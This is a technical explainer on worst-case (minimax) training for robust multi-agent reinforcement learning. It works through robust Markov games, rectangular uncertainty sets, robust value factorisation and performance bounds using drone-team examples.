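# Minimax and worst-case training for robust multi-agent coordination

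## Teams trained by reinforcement learning, and what worst-case training changes

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Researchers use it for problems such as steering quadrotor swarms and controlling traffic signals. Training mostly happens in simulation, and no simulator matches the world exactly. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulated environments often fail under real-world uncertainties. One response is worst-case training, or minimax training, in which designers specify a set of things that could go wrong and train the team to do as well as possible under the most harmful of them.

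### A drone team as a Markov game

In a simple example, three drones must spread out over three targets, one drone to a target, without hitting each other. This closely resembles "cooperative navigation", a test task used by Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Time runs in short steps. The *state* is the full description of the situation at a given step, which here means where every drone and target is and how fast each drone is moving. No single drone has access to the full state. Each drone receives an *observation*, such as the relative positions of whatever its camera picks up, and chooses an *action*, such as a velocity command. The simulator then moves to the next state and gives the team a *reward*, which here is one point for each target with a drone above it, minus a penalty for every collision. A *policy* is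 the rule, possibly a random one, that an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network.

The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in Lowe and colleagues' experiments, a point earned twenty steps from now counts for about 0.36 of a point today, and a team that covered all three targets from the first step on would collect a discounted total of $3/(1-0.95) = 60$. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that for most algorithms the computation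 grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so problems with $\gamma$ closer to 1 are harder to solve.

A *Markov game* for $N$ agents consists of a set of states $S$, an action set $A_i$ for each agent, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r_i$ for each agent, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the current joint action. With one agent, the model reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. The agents' reward functions may conflict, as in a pursuit, or partly agree.

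The drone team is a special case in which all agents share one reward and each sees only part of the state. This case is called a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ can depend only on $\tau_i$, its own history of observations and actions.

That restriction makes the problem much harder. A single agent with a noisy camera can compress its history into one estimate of the state, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a team generally has no such estimate, because its members have seen different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Practical methods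 therefore compute approximately good team policies, even when the problem includes no disturbance.

### Training together, acting apart

If each drone learned on its own and treated the other two as part of the environment, that environment would keep changing, because the other two are also learning. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) lists this "moving target" problem among the field's standing difficulties. Assigning credit is also hard, because when the reward depends on everyone's actions, a drone gets only a noisy signal about whether its own action helped. Lowe and colleagues give a toy game with two actions per agent and a reward for full coordination. In this game, the chance that a one-sample estimate points the learner in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$, so each extra agent halves it.

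The common remedy is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The training code can use the full state held in the simulator, provided that the finished policies run on local observations alone. Actor-critic methods suit this arrangement. They train an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return. The training code uses the critic's estimates to decide which way to adjust the actor. Only the actor flies the drone, so the critic can use any information in the simulator. A *centralised critic* takes in all agents' observations and actions during training, and the designers discard it at deployment.

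Lowe and colleagues built the multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm, MADDPG, on this idea. Each agent $i$ has a deterministic actor $\mu_i(o_i)$ and a critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, where $x$ stands for the observations of all agents. The algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and draws random batches from it. For each stored step it fits the critic to the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N),$$

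that is, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, with every agent's next action coming from a slowly updated copy of its policy. It then nudges the actor $\mu_i$ in the direction in which $Q_i$ rises as agent $i$'s own action changes. The moving-target problem eases because, once all the actions are inputs, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on whose policies produced them. In cooperative navigation with two agents, MADDPG had roughly half as many collisions per episode as agents trained separately with the single-agent version of the algorithm.

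Because the critic in this design takes every agent's action as an input, it can also estimate how much worse the outcome would be if a teammate acted differently, which matters for robustness.

MAPPO, the second common base, comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021). It adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular single-agent method that limits how far each update can move the policy and learns from fresh experience instead of a long-lived buffer. MAPPO's critic is a value function $V(s)$ that takes global information as input and estimates the return from a state. Interchangeable agents share one set of network weights. Across four test suites, Yu and colleagues found MAPPO competitive with or better than more specialised methods in most environments. A version whose critic had only local information got slightly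 lower final returns on two of the three small navigation and communication tasks, and very similar results in the StarCraft battles. A centralised critic is therefore useful, but on these tasks it contributes less to performance than the argument for it might suggest.

Sources disagree on whether MADDPG is still widely used. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) says it no longer is, though its ideas are everywhere. In 2025, Li, Mao and colleagues still count it among three widely used algorithms that handle continuous control, along with MAPPO and a related algorithm for agents of different kinds. The disagreement hardly matters for robust training, since many worst-case variants start from either MADDPG or MAPPO.

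### The ordinary objective and the worst-case objective

Write $u$ for a *perturbation*, any departure from the undisturbed training environment, and $u_0$ for no perturbation. The undisturbed environment is the *nominal model*, and the return a policy earns there is its *nominal performance*. Let $J(\pi; u)$ be the expected return of the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ with $u$ in force:

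$$J(\pi; u) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, u}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The two objectives are then

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi; u_0) \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\; J(\pi; u).$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ is the *uncertainty set*. Usually one number, its *radius* or *budget*, fixes how large it is: a top wind speed, say, or the greatest error in a position reading. At radius zero the set contains only $u_0$ and the two objectives coincide. A perturbation inside $\mathcal{U}$ is *modelled* and one outside it is *unmodelled*, and the worst-case objective gives unmodelled perturbations no weight whatever. (Strictly, the second formula is a maximin. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, admit as much in a footnote and keep the familiar word.)

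An example with invented numbers shows how the two objectives can select different policies. Under policy A, the drones take the shortest routes to their targets and pass close to one another. Under policy B, they keep their distance and arrive later. In still air, A earns 50 and B earns 40. In a strong gust, A's drones collide and it earns 10, while B still earns 35. The ordinary objective selects A. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains still air and the gust, the worst-case value is 10 for A and 35 for B, so the worst-case objective selects B, even though B earns 10 less than A in still air.

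The set can be too large as well as too small. If it also contained a storm in which no drone can fly, A and B would both score zero in the worst case, and the objective would rank them equally.

Worst-case training can also change what kind of policy is best. Littman notes that every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. A deterministic policy can fail against an adversary that moves at the same time. His example is rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent can consistently beat any fixed choice, but choosing each option with probability one third guarantees an average score of zero. A patrol that always sends the same drone first has a similar weakness if a jammer can learn the order.

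The formulas above assume that all agents share one return. When agents have separate rewards, there may not be a policy that is best for all of them. The natural goal is then a *robust equilibrium*, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own worst-case return by changing only its own policy.

### Where a perturbation can enter

So far $u$ could be anything. In the literature it enters at one of four places:

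- Dynamics or reward: the transition function or the reward function differs from the nominal one. A steady crosswind pushes all three drones east.
- Observations: what reaches the policy differs from the truth. One drone's position fix is off by two metres.
- Actions: what the agent does differs from what its policy chose. A worn motor delivers four fifths of the commanded thrust.
- Other agents: a teammate follows a different policy from the one it had in training. One drone, hijacked or running old software, parks above a target that another drone already covers.

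*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, implements this kind of list in software. An "observation-disruptor" replaces the true state $s$ with a perturbed version $\tilde{s} = D(s)$ before the agent sees it, and an "action-disruptor" alters the action before or during execution. The environment's dynamics may also drift from the nominal ones.

In a team, perturbations can also differ in how many agents they affect. Li, Mao and colleagues apply observation and action disturbances either to every agent with a budget of 0.1 or to a single agent with a budget of 0.2. Their action disturbance replaces the policy $\pi$ with the mixture $(1-\epsilon)\pi + \epsilon\hat{\pi}$, where $\hat{\pi}$ may be random or trained to do damage. When it affects one agent at $\epsilon = 0.2$, that agent follows $\hat{\pi}$ a fifth of the time. The distinction between a faulty action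 and a faulty teammate is thus partly a matter of classification, and Li, Mao and colleagues treat both as action uncertainty.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) hypothesize that a policy robust to all disturbing forces should also cope with changes in friction or mass. They reason that unexpectedly high friction is much like an extra force against the direction of motion. The hypothesis is plausible for mechanics, but far less obvious for a team dealing with a false position reading or a rogue member, since neither closely resembles a physical force.

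### Random disturbances and worst-case disturbances

There is a simpler way to prepare a team for trouble, which is to vary the simulator at random during training. Each episode draws a new wind speed or a new level of sensor noise, and the team learns to do well on average. This is *domain randomisation*, and its objective replaces the minimum with an expectation over some chosen distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

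$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[J(\pi; u)\right].$$

In the invented example, suppose the gust blows in one episode in ten. Policy A then averages 46 and B averages 39.5, so randomised training still favours A, the policy that crashes in a gust. It favours B only when gusts come in more than two episodes out of seven. Averaging lets high scores in ordinary episodes offset rare disasters, and whether that is a fault depends on the application. The worst-case objective has the opposite bias, because it gives a gust the same weight whether it comes once a century or every afternoon.

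Pinto and colleagues discuss a compromise, *conditional value at risk*, which averages the return over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. As $\alpha$ shrinks, this measure moves from the average over all cases towards the worst case.

Worst-case training also takes more computation than randomised training, which needs only a draw from $\mathcal{D}$. Worst-case training has to search for the most harmful $u$, which changes whenever the policy does.

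Littman's 1994 experiment remains a clear small illustration of the difference. Two players contest a ball on a four-by-five grid, a stripped-down game of soccer. Littman trained some players with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state and assumes that the best action will follow. He trained others with his own minimax-Q, which learns a value $Q(s,a,o)$ for each pairing of own action $a$ and opponent's action $o$, then solves a small linear program in each state to find the mixed strategy with the best guaranteed value:

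$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{o}\; \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o).$$

Littman trained each method twice, for a million steps each time, once against an opponent that moved at random and once against a copy of itself. He then froze the four policies and tested them. In the final test, each policy played a challenger trained specifically to beat it.

| Policy (% of games won) | Against random play | Against a hand-built player | Against its own trained challenger |
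|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The four players perform about equally well against random play, but both Q-learners lose every game against an opponent trained to beat them. This result needs careful interpretation, because Littman attributes the losses largely to Q-learning's deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax players win only 35 and 37.5 per cent of their games against such opponents, which indicates that their training had not converged, since an optimal policy would break even with any challenger.

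What strikes me as most instructive in most retellings would be the last column, but the first row deserves a look too.

The minimax player trained only against random opponents did almost as well as the one trained against a strong opponent. Minimax-Q's update rule takes a minimum over the opponent's actions, so it accounts for the worst reply even when the opponent never makes it.

That works only when the replies are few enough to enumerate. A drone in continuous wind faces too many possible disturbances. Pinto and colleagues replaced the enumeration with a second neural network. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a protagonist learns the task while an adversary applies forces to the robot and receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. The protagonist trains for some iterations with the adversary frozen, then the roles swap. Pinto and colleagues chose a learning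 adversary because a protagonist could overfit to a fixed one, and random sampling would seldom find the most damaging forces. The maximum force serves as the budget. With a learned adversary, the protagonist trains against the worst disturbance the adversary has found, which may be milder than the worst in the set.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated single-robot tasks, with 50 training runs per task, against the same learning method without an adversary. RARL policies performed better when the test changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. They showed no obvious loss of performance in undisturbed conditions, where the best RARL policy scored higher on two tasks (5,444 against 5,093 for a running "half-cheetah", for instance), tied on one and scored slightly lower on the other two. In a later study of vehicle control, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous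 Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the RARL variants did poorly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary grew too strong for the protagonist to recover. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) propose a replacement for the usual zero-sum form, which they warn can produce overly cautious agents and unstable training.

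### Where the idea came from

Planning against uncertain dynamics is older than deep learning. Satia and Lave wrote about Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, and White and Eldeib about imprecise probabilities in 1994; *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (2022) cites both. Robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities may be any member of a given set, became an active field in the mid-2000s by Grand-Clément's account, with papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. Grand-Clément shows that these models are equivalent to a type of two-player game. In control engineering, $H_\infty$ control similarly treats modelling error as a hostile disturbance. Morimoto and Doya brought this approach to reinforcement learning in 2005, and Pinto and colleagues extended their formulation with deep networks in 2017. Littman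 had introduced Markov games to machine learning in 1994, but his algorithm covered only two players with opposed interests, which, as he acknowledged, excludes cooperation. In 2019 Li, Wu and colleagues applied the minimax idea to games with several learning agents in M3DDPG, which adds a minimisation over the other agents' actions to MADDPG's centralised critic.

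## Theory: robust Markov games and what their guarantee says

Most of the theory rests on a model called the *robust Markov game*. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credits Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall with introducing it in 2011 and proving that equilibria exist. They worked in operations research and applied it to a queueing problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues brought the model into multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 with *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. The gap between simulated and real autonomous car racing prompted their work.

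### One opponent for each agent

A robust Markov game replaces the transition function and each agent's reward function with sets. For every state $s$, the set $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the transition probabilities that might be true, and the set $\mathcal{R}_{i,s}$ contains the rewards that might be true for agent $i$. The model does not require a probability distribution over either set.

A *Bellman equation* defines the value of a state through the reward earned now and the values of the states that may follow. In the robust game, agent $i$'s equation is

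$$V_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{R_i\in\mathcal{R}_{i,s},\;P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_{a}\ \prod_{j=1}^{N}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)\Big(R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')\Big),$$

where $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ is the joint action and the other agents' policies stay fixed. It reads best from the inside. The bracket holds the reward for one joint action plus the discounted value of wherever the game goes next, and the outer sum averages this over the joint actions that the policies produce. An imaginary player called *nature* then picks the rewards and probabilities that make the average lowest for agent $i$. Agent $i$ picks the action probabilities that make this lowest average as high as possible. In a robust equilibrium, every agent's policy solves its own version of the equation at once.

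Each agent faces its own nature, which picks the worst model for that agent. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, therefore count a robust game of $n$ agents as a game of $2n$ players. If two drones had separate rewards, one might prepare for an east wind and the other for a west wind, although the wind can't blow both ways at once. If the drones share one reward and one uncertainty set, their natures minimize the same reward, so one worst model serves for both.

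In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so their values add up to zero. With separate natures, each player's robust value is calculated under the model that is worst for that player, so the two values usually add up to less than zero. Roch and Wang (2026) explain in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* that the game may then no longer have a single value that is the same whichever player optimises first, as it does in the classical result.

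Zhang and colleagues show that if a game has finitely many states and actions, and its uncertainty sets are compact (closed and bounded, so that a worst case exists), then it has at least one robust equilibrium in which each policy depends only on the current state. Drones with continuous velocity commands meet the finite-action condition only after someone rounds the commands to a finite list. The theorem also assumes that every agent sees the full state, which no drone in the running example does.

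The existence of a robust equilibrium can also depend on discounting. Roch and Wang construct a two-player game with three states and two actions that has no such equilibrium when players care about their average reward over an unlimited future. A small change in a player's policy lets nature move the game permanently into a different group of states, so the long-run reward changes abruptly. They prove that an equilibrium exists under extra assumptions, for instance that every state remains reachable from every other whatever the players and nature do.

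Shi and colleagues illustrate what a robust equilibrium can offer with a game between a fisherman and a law enforcer. The state counts the fisherman's punishments, and at 100 he loses his licence. The ordinary equilibrium ends with the licence revoked when one parameter of the environment is 0.049, but with no punishment when it is 0.051. The robust equilibrium is the same at both values. This is a single game built to make the point, but it shows that an error far smaller than most simulators make can reverse the outcome of the ordinary equilibrium.

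### Rectangularity, and the jammer it cannot describe

The Bellman equation works through the game one state at a time. That is legitimate only if nature can also choose one state at a time, without a choice made here limiting its choices elsewhere. This condition is *rectangularity*. Under *s-rectangularity* the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets, one per state. Under the stricter *(s,a)-rectangularity* there is a separate set for every pair of state and joint action:

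$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,\,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

The transition function can be viewed as a table in which each row lists the next-state probabilities for one state and one joint action. Nature can alter each row independently of the others.

Real disturbances seldom form a rectangular set. Suppose a drone team must cross two valleys, and an adversary has placed a single jammer in one of them. The mission earns 15 points, and crossing the jammed valley loses 10. In the worst case the team nets 5, so it should fly. But the smallest rectangular set that contains both possible placements also includes the case where both valleys are jammed. The worst case over that set is $-5$, so the team stays home. A jammer of unknown but constant strength causes a similar problem, because a rectangular set lets the strength vary from state to state.

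A rectangular set can contain a disturbance that is correlated across rows, but it can't express the correlation. The guaranteed return is therefore still valid but too pessimistic. The set can express correlation *within* a row, because a row describes where the whole team goes next and so can include all three drones losing their radio link at the same instant.

How distance between rows is measured matters at least as much. Much of the theory uses *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two lists give to the same event. If all the links fail together in one step out of a hundred, the row changes by at most 0.01. If a steady crosswind pushes a drone one cell east on a grid where moves are otherwise certain, the row changes by 1, because the old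 and new destinations don't overlap. A set of radius 0.1 therefore includes the link failures but not the crosswind. In Wang's version, nature may even send the game to states that the nominal model never reaches. Shi and colleagues list alternatives, including Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the probability has to move.

### Averaging teammates before or after the worst case

Under total variation the inner step of the Bellman equation has its own name, the *robust backup*. For a row $p$, a radius $\rho$ and a list $u$ of next-state values, it is

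$$\mathcal{T}_\rho(p,u)=\min_{q:\ \mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,u(s').$$

Wang gives a small example in which this operation behaves differently from an ordinary average. One state is worth 0 and another 1, and the radius is $1/2$. A teammate tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. One of the resulting joint actions always leads to the state worth 0, and the other always leads to the state worth 1.

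If we compute each row's backup before averaging, the row that leads to the worthless state gives 0, which nature cannot lower. On the other row, nature moves half the probability to the worthless state, so the backup is $1/2$. The average is $1/4$. If we average the rows first, the combined row gives each state probability $1/2$. Nature then moves the good state's half to the worthless state, and the backup is 0. With no uncertainty, either order would give $1/2$.

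The gap arises because nature's allowance on the first row has no effect, whereas once the rows are merged, nature can use the whole allowance to lower the value. Averaging the rows before taking the worst case never gives a higher value than taking the worst case for each row and then averaging. A drone therefore can't treat its teammates' random choices as part of the environment and then plan for the worst environment, because it would be solving a more pessimistic game than the one defined above. It has to keep track of joint actions, and their number multiplies with every added agent, which is one reason for the number of samples needed in the next section.

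### A stable plan can be a poor one

An equilibrium rules out gains from deviating alone. For a team, that is much weaker than a promise of the best plan.

Suppose two drones must lift a load together, and each chooses to fly to the north site or the south site. They share this reward:

| | Drone 2 north | Drone 2 south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 north | 10 | 0 |
| Drone 1 south | 0 | 4 |

Wind may take up to 2 points off any entry. The guaranteed returns are then 8 if both drones go north, 2 if both go south and $-2$ if they split up. Both going north is a robust equilibrium. So is both going south, since a drone that switches alone lowers the guarantee from 2 to $-2$. In a third equilibrium, each drone goes north with probability $2/7$, and the guaranteed return is only about 0.86. An algorithm that converges to any of these has found a robust equilibrium, so it satisfies the theorem even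 if the team is guaranteed only 2 when 8 was available.

When all agents share one reward and one uncertainty set, the joint plan with the highest worst-case return must be a robust equilibrium. If one agent could raise that return by changing only its own part of the plan, the plan would not be the best. However, a team that finds an equilibrium has not necessarily found this plan.

The definition implies two further limits. The equilibrium rules out gains only in *worst-case* return, so a drone may well do better on a calm day by switching to a riskier route. The guaranteed return also assumes that teammates follow their policies. If the other drone goes to the wrong site, the guaranteed return falls from 8 to $-2$, even though wind and rewards stay within their sets.

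### Just outside the set

The robust value is the policy's minimum value over the uncertainty set, so the policy achieves at least that value under every model in the set. The definition gives no guarantee for models outside the set, but a short calculation shows how quickly the guarantee can decay there.

Suppose a game has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the joint policy is fixed. The policy's robust value is its worst-case value over models in which every row lies within total-variation distance $\rho$ of its nominal row. Suppose also that every row of the true model lies within $\rho+\delta$ of its nominal row.

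Each true row is then within $\delta$ of some row in the set. To find one, start at the nominal row and move in a straight line towards the true row until the allowance $\rho$ runs out. By rectangularity the model assembled from all these nearby rows also belongs to the set, so the policy earns at least its robust value there. What remains is the difference between that model and the true one. After step $h$ at most $H-h$ points are still to come, so misplacing a share $\delta$ of the probability costs at most $\delta(H-h)$. Over all the steps this adds up to

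$$\delta\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}(H-h)=\frac{\delta H(H-1)}{2}.$$

For $H=100$ and $\delta=0.01$ that is 49.5 points out of a possible 100.

The policy never actually loses that much, because the sum charges the team repeatedly for being thrown off a course it has already left. A tighter argument runs the two models side by side. At each step one can match their random draws so that they agree with probability at least $1-\delta$, and they share the same history after $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^k$. Only after they part can rewards differ, by at most 1 per step. The loss is therefore at most

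$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\big(1-(1-\delta)^k\big)=H-\frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta},$$

or about 36.6 points in the same case.

| Excess over the radius, $\delta$ ($H=100$) | Simple ceiling | Tighter ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 (vacuous) | 80.1 |

The tighter figure can occur. Suppose a team earns 1 point per step over 100 steps, but nothing after it crashes. With a radius of zero and a nominal model in which the team never crashes, the robust value is 100. If the true chance of a crash is 0.01 per step, the team earns 63.4 on average. With a radius of 0.01, the robust value would have been 63.4, and a true crash rate of 0.02 would have lowered the average return to 43.4.

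The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the true model moves outside the set. For small excesses, the loss grows in proportion to $\delta$ and roughly with the square of the mission's length, so an error that is harmless over ten steps can be serious over a hundred. This applies only to errors that are small in total variation. The steady crosswind from the grid example has a $\delta$ close to 1, so both bounds are useless there. The calculation also doesn't cover a false position reading, which changes the actions the policy chooses but leaves the transition table unchanged.

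### Robustness as a penalty on the policy

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective that depends on the policy. Practitioners often use it to stabilise learning, and many have noticed that it also seems to make policies more robust. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* that regularisation and robustness are often the same thing in games with uncertain rewards.

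The one-step case shows why. Let $r_i$ be agent $i$'s nominal reward table, $R$ an error in it, and $\pi_{-i}$ the other agents' joint action probabilities. The worst-case reward splits into two parts:

$$\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_i}\ \pi_i^\top(r_i+R)\,\pi_{-i}\;=\;\pi_i^\top r_i\,\pi_{-i}\;-\;\Omega_i(\pi),\qquad \Omega_i(\pi)=\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}_i}\big(-\pi_i^\top R\,\pi_{-i}\big).$$

The second part is a penalty equal to the greatest damage that the set can do to this policy. A joint policy is a robust equilibrium of the first game exactly when it is an ordinary equilibrium of the game with the penalty. McMahan and colleagues extend this result to multi-step games by working backwards from the last step, provided that the set is s-rectangular.

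The shape of the uncertainty set determines the form of the penalty, and its size determines the weight. In the load-lifting game, wind could take 2 points off every entry. The penalty is then 2 whatever the drones do, so it doesn't affect their choices, and the robust game has the same equilibria as the ordinary one. Suppose instead that the square root of the errors' summed squares is at most $\alpha$, so the error in one entry can be large only if the others are small. For two drones the penalty becomes $\alpha\lVert\pi_1\rVert_2\lVert\pi_2\rVert_2$, which is $\alpha$ if each drone always makes the same choice and $\alpha/2$ if each tosses a fair coin. Robustness against this set therefore favours randomising, for much the same reason as in rock, paper, scissors.

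The equivalence is less informative for entropy regularisation, a popular method that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. McMahan and colleagues match it to an uncertainty set that depends on the policy under evaluation, and on that basis describe the resulting policies as provably robust. I don't think much follows from this half of the result, because any non-negative penalty corresponds to some policy-dependent set, the one where every reward may fall by the amount of the penalty. A designer who wants to know which winds the drones can survive needs a set that does not change with the policy, like the ball in the previous paragraph.

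Uncertain transitions also have an equivalent penalty, but it depends on the values of later states as well as the policy, so one can no longer simply add it to a standard training loss.

### One worst case for the whole team

In the load-lifting game, the equilibrium concept does not rank 8 above 2. Teams with a shared reward can instead maximise their worst-case return directly. This is hard to execute because each drone must pick its own action from its own observations. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adapting a family of methods called *value factorisation*.

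These methods learn a team score $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for joint actions and an individual score $Q_i$ for each agent. At deployment, each agent takes the action with its own highest score. This works if the agents' choices together form a joint action with the highest team score, a property called the *individual-global-max* (IGM) principle. To achieve this, VDN makes the team score the sum of the individual scores. QMIX allows any combination in which the team score never falls when an individual score rises. QTRAN drops that restriction and adds training terms meant to keep the team and individual scores consistent. Qu and colleagues require the same property when both the team and individual scores are worst-case scores, and call it distributionally robust IGM (DrIGM).

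The obvious recipe is to give each agent its own worst-case score. An example from Qu and colleagues shows how it fails. Two agents have two actions each, and there are two possible models:

| Joint action | Team score, model 1 | Team score, model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

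Within each model, the team score is a sum of individual scores, so ordinary VDN would work. But when each agent takes the lower of its own two scores for every action, the two agents prepare for different models. The first agent then prefers action 2 and the second prefers action 1. This pair of actions guarantees a team score of 0.6, while another pair would guarantee 0.7.

Qu and colleagues' main theorem has the agents share a worst case. Their rule takes the joint action with the best worst-case team score, finds the model that is worst for it, and has every agent use its individual scores from that model. The theorem assumes a rectangular set, and without that assumption the shared rule can fail too. In the example, the two models don't form a rectangular set, because the rows for (1, 2) and (2, 1) change together or not at all. Both models give the joint action (1, 1) a score of 0.7,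 so either can serve as the shared worst case. But the agents choose (2, 1) under model 1 and (1, 2) under model 2, and neither joint action has the best worst-case score.

A rectangular set would also contain a third model that combines the bad rows and reproduces the last column. That model is worst for all four joint actions, and agents that anchor on it can reach 0.7. But it is no longer a sum of individual scores, since $0.7+0.7$ differs from $0.4+0.6$. QMIX can't represent it either, because one agent's better action now depends on what the other does. The load-lifting game has the same structure. The theorem requires every model in the set to factorise, and a rectangular set, whose rows vary independently, will often contain models that don't. QTRAN's looser condition can accommodate the load-lifting game, so QTRAN is the safer choice when coordination is the only difficulty.

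Qu and colleagues prove that the robust team score never exceeds the true one if the conditions hold and the test environment lies in the set. They also assume that the agents' observations together determine the full state.

In one of the two versions they train, the change to the algorithm is surprisingly small. The *contamination* set lets nature replace the next-state distribution with anything it likes, with probability $\rho$. If the worst it can do is a failure state worth zero, the training target becomes

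$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q_{\text{tot}}(h',a')\Big],$$

where $h'$ is the agents' joint history after the next step. This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\rho=0.1$, robust training is ordinary training at 0.855.

Qu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated heating and cooling of buildings. They trained each policy on one environment and evaluated it under a different climate and season, with five training runs per method. GroupDR, an earlier robust method, trained on several environments. The scores are normalised returns with standard errors:

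| Method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

The gain for VDN is large, though GroupDR matches it. The gain for QMIX is smaller than the standard errors. When only the season changed, the total-variation versions beat the non-robust ones by 0.02 to 0.05. Qu and colleagues chose the radius based on performance in two shifted environments, so their choice used some information about the kind of shift to expect.

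Qu and colleagues also trained the contamination version on a StarCraft battle and tested it with random noise added to the enemy positions that each agent sees. Small values of $\rho$ raised the win rate, and larger ones lowered it again. They interpret this as agreement with their theory, which seems too strong a reading. Continuous noise on a nearly deterministic reading moves the affected row by almost the maximum distance, so the test environment lies far outside any uncertainty set with a small radius, and the proven lower bound doesn't apply to it. The improvement is evidence that robustness sometimes carries over to an unmodelled disturbance, but the theorem doesn't explain why it did here.

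## Theory: what it takes to compute and learn a robust equilibrium

Finding a robust equilibrium takes computing time, even when one is known to exist and the designer knows the nominal model and the uncertainty sets. If the designer doesn't know the nominal model, finding an equilibrium also takes samples. Each sample is one observed transition from a state and a joint action to a next state.

### Why a robust Nash equilibrium is hard to compute

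In the equilibria described so far, each agent chooses its actions independently of the others. Game theorists call such an equilibrium a *Nash equilibrium*, and its worst-case version a robust Nash equilibrium.

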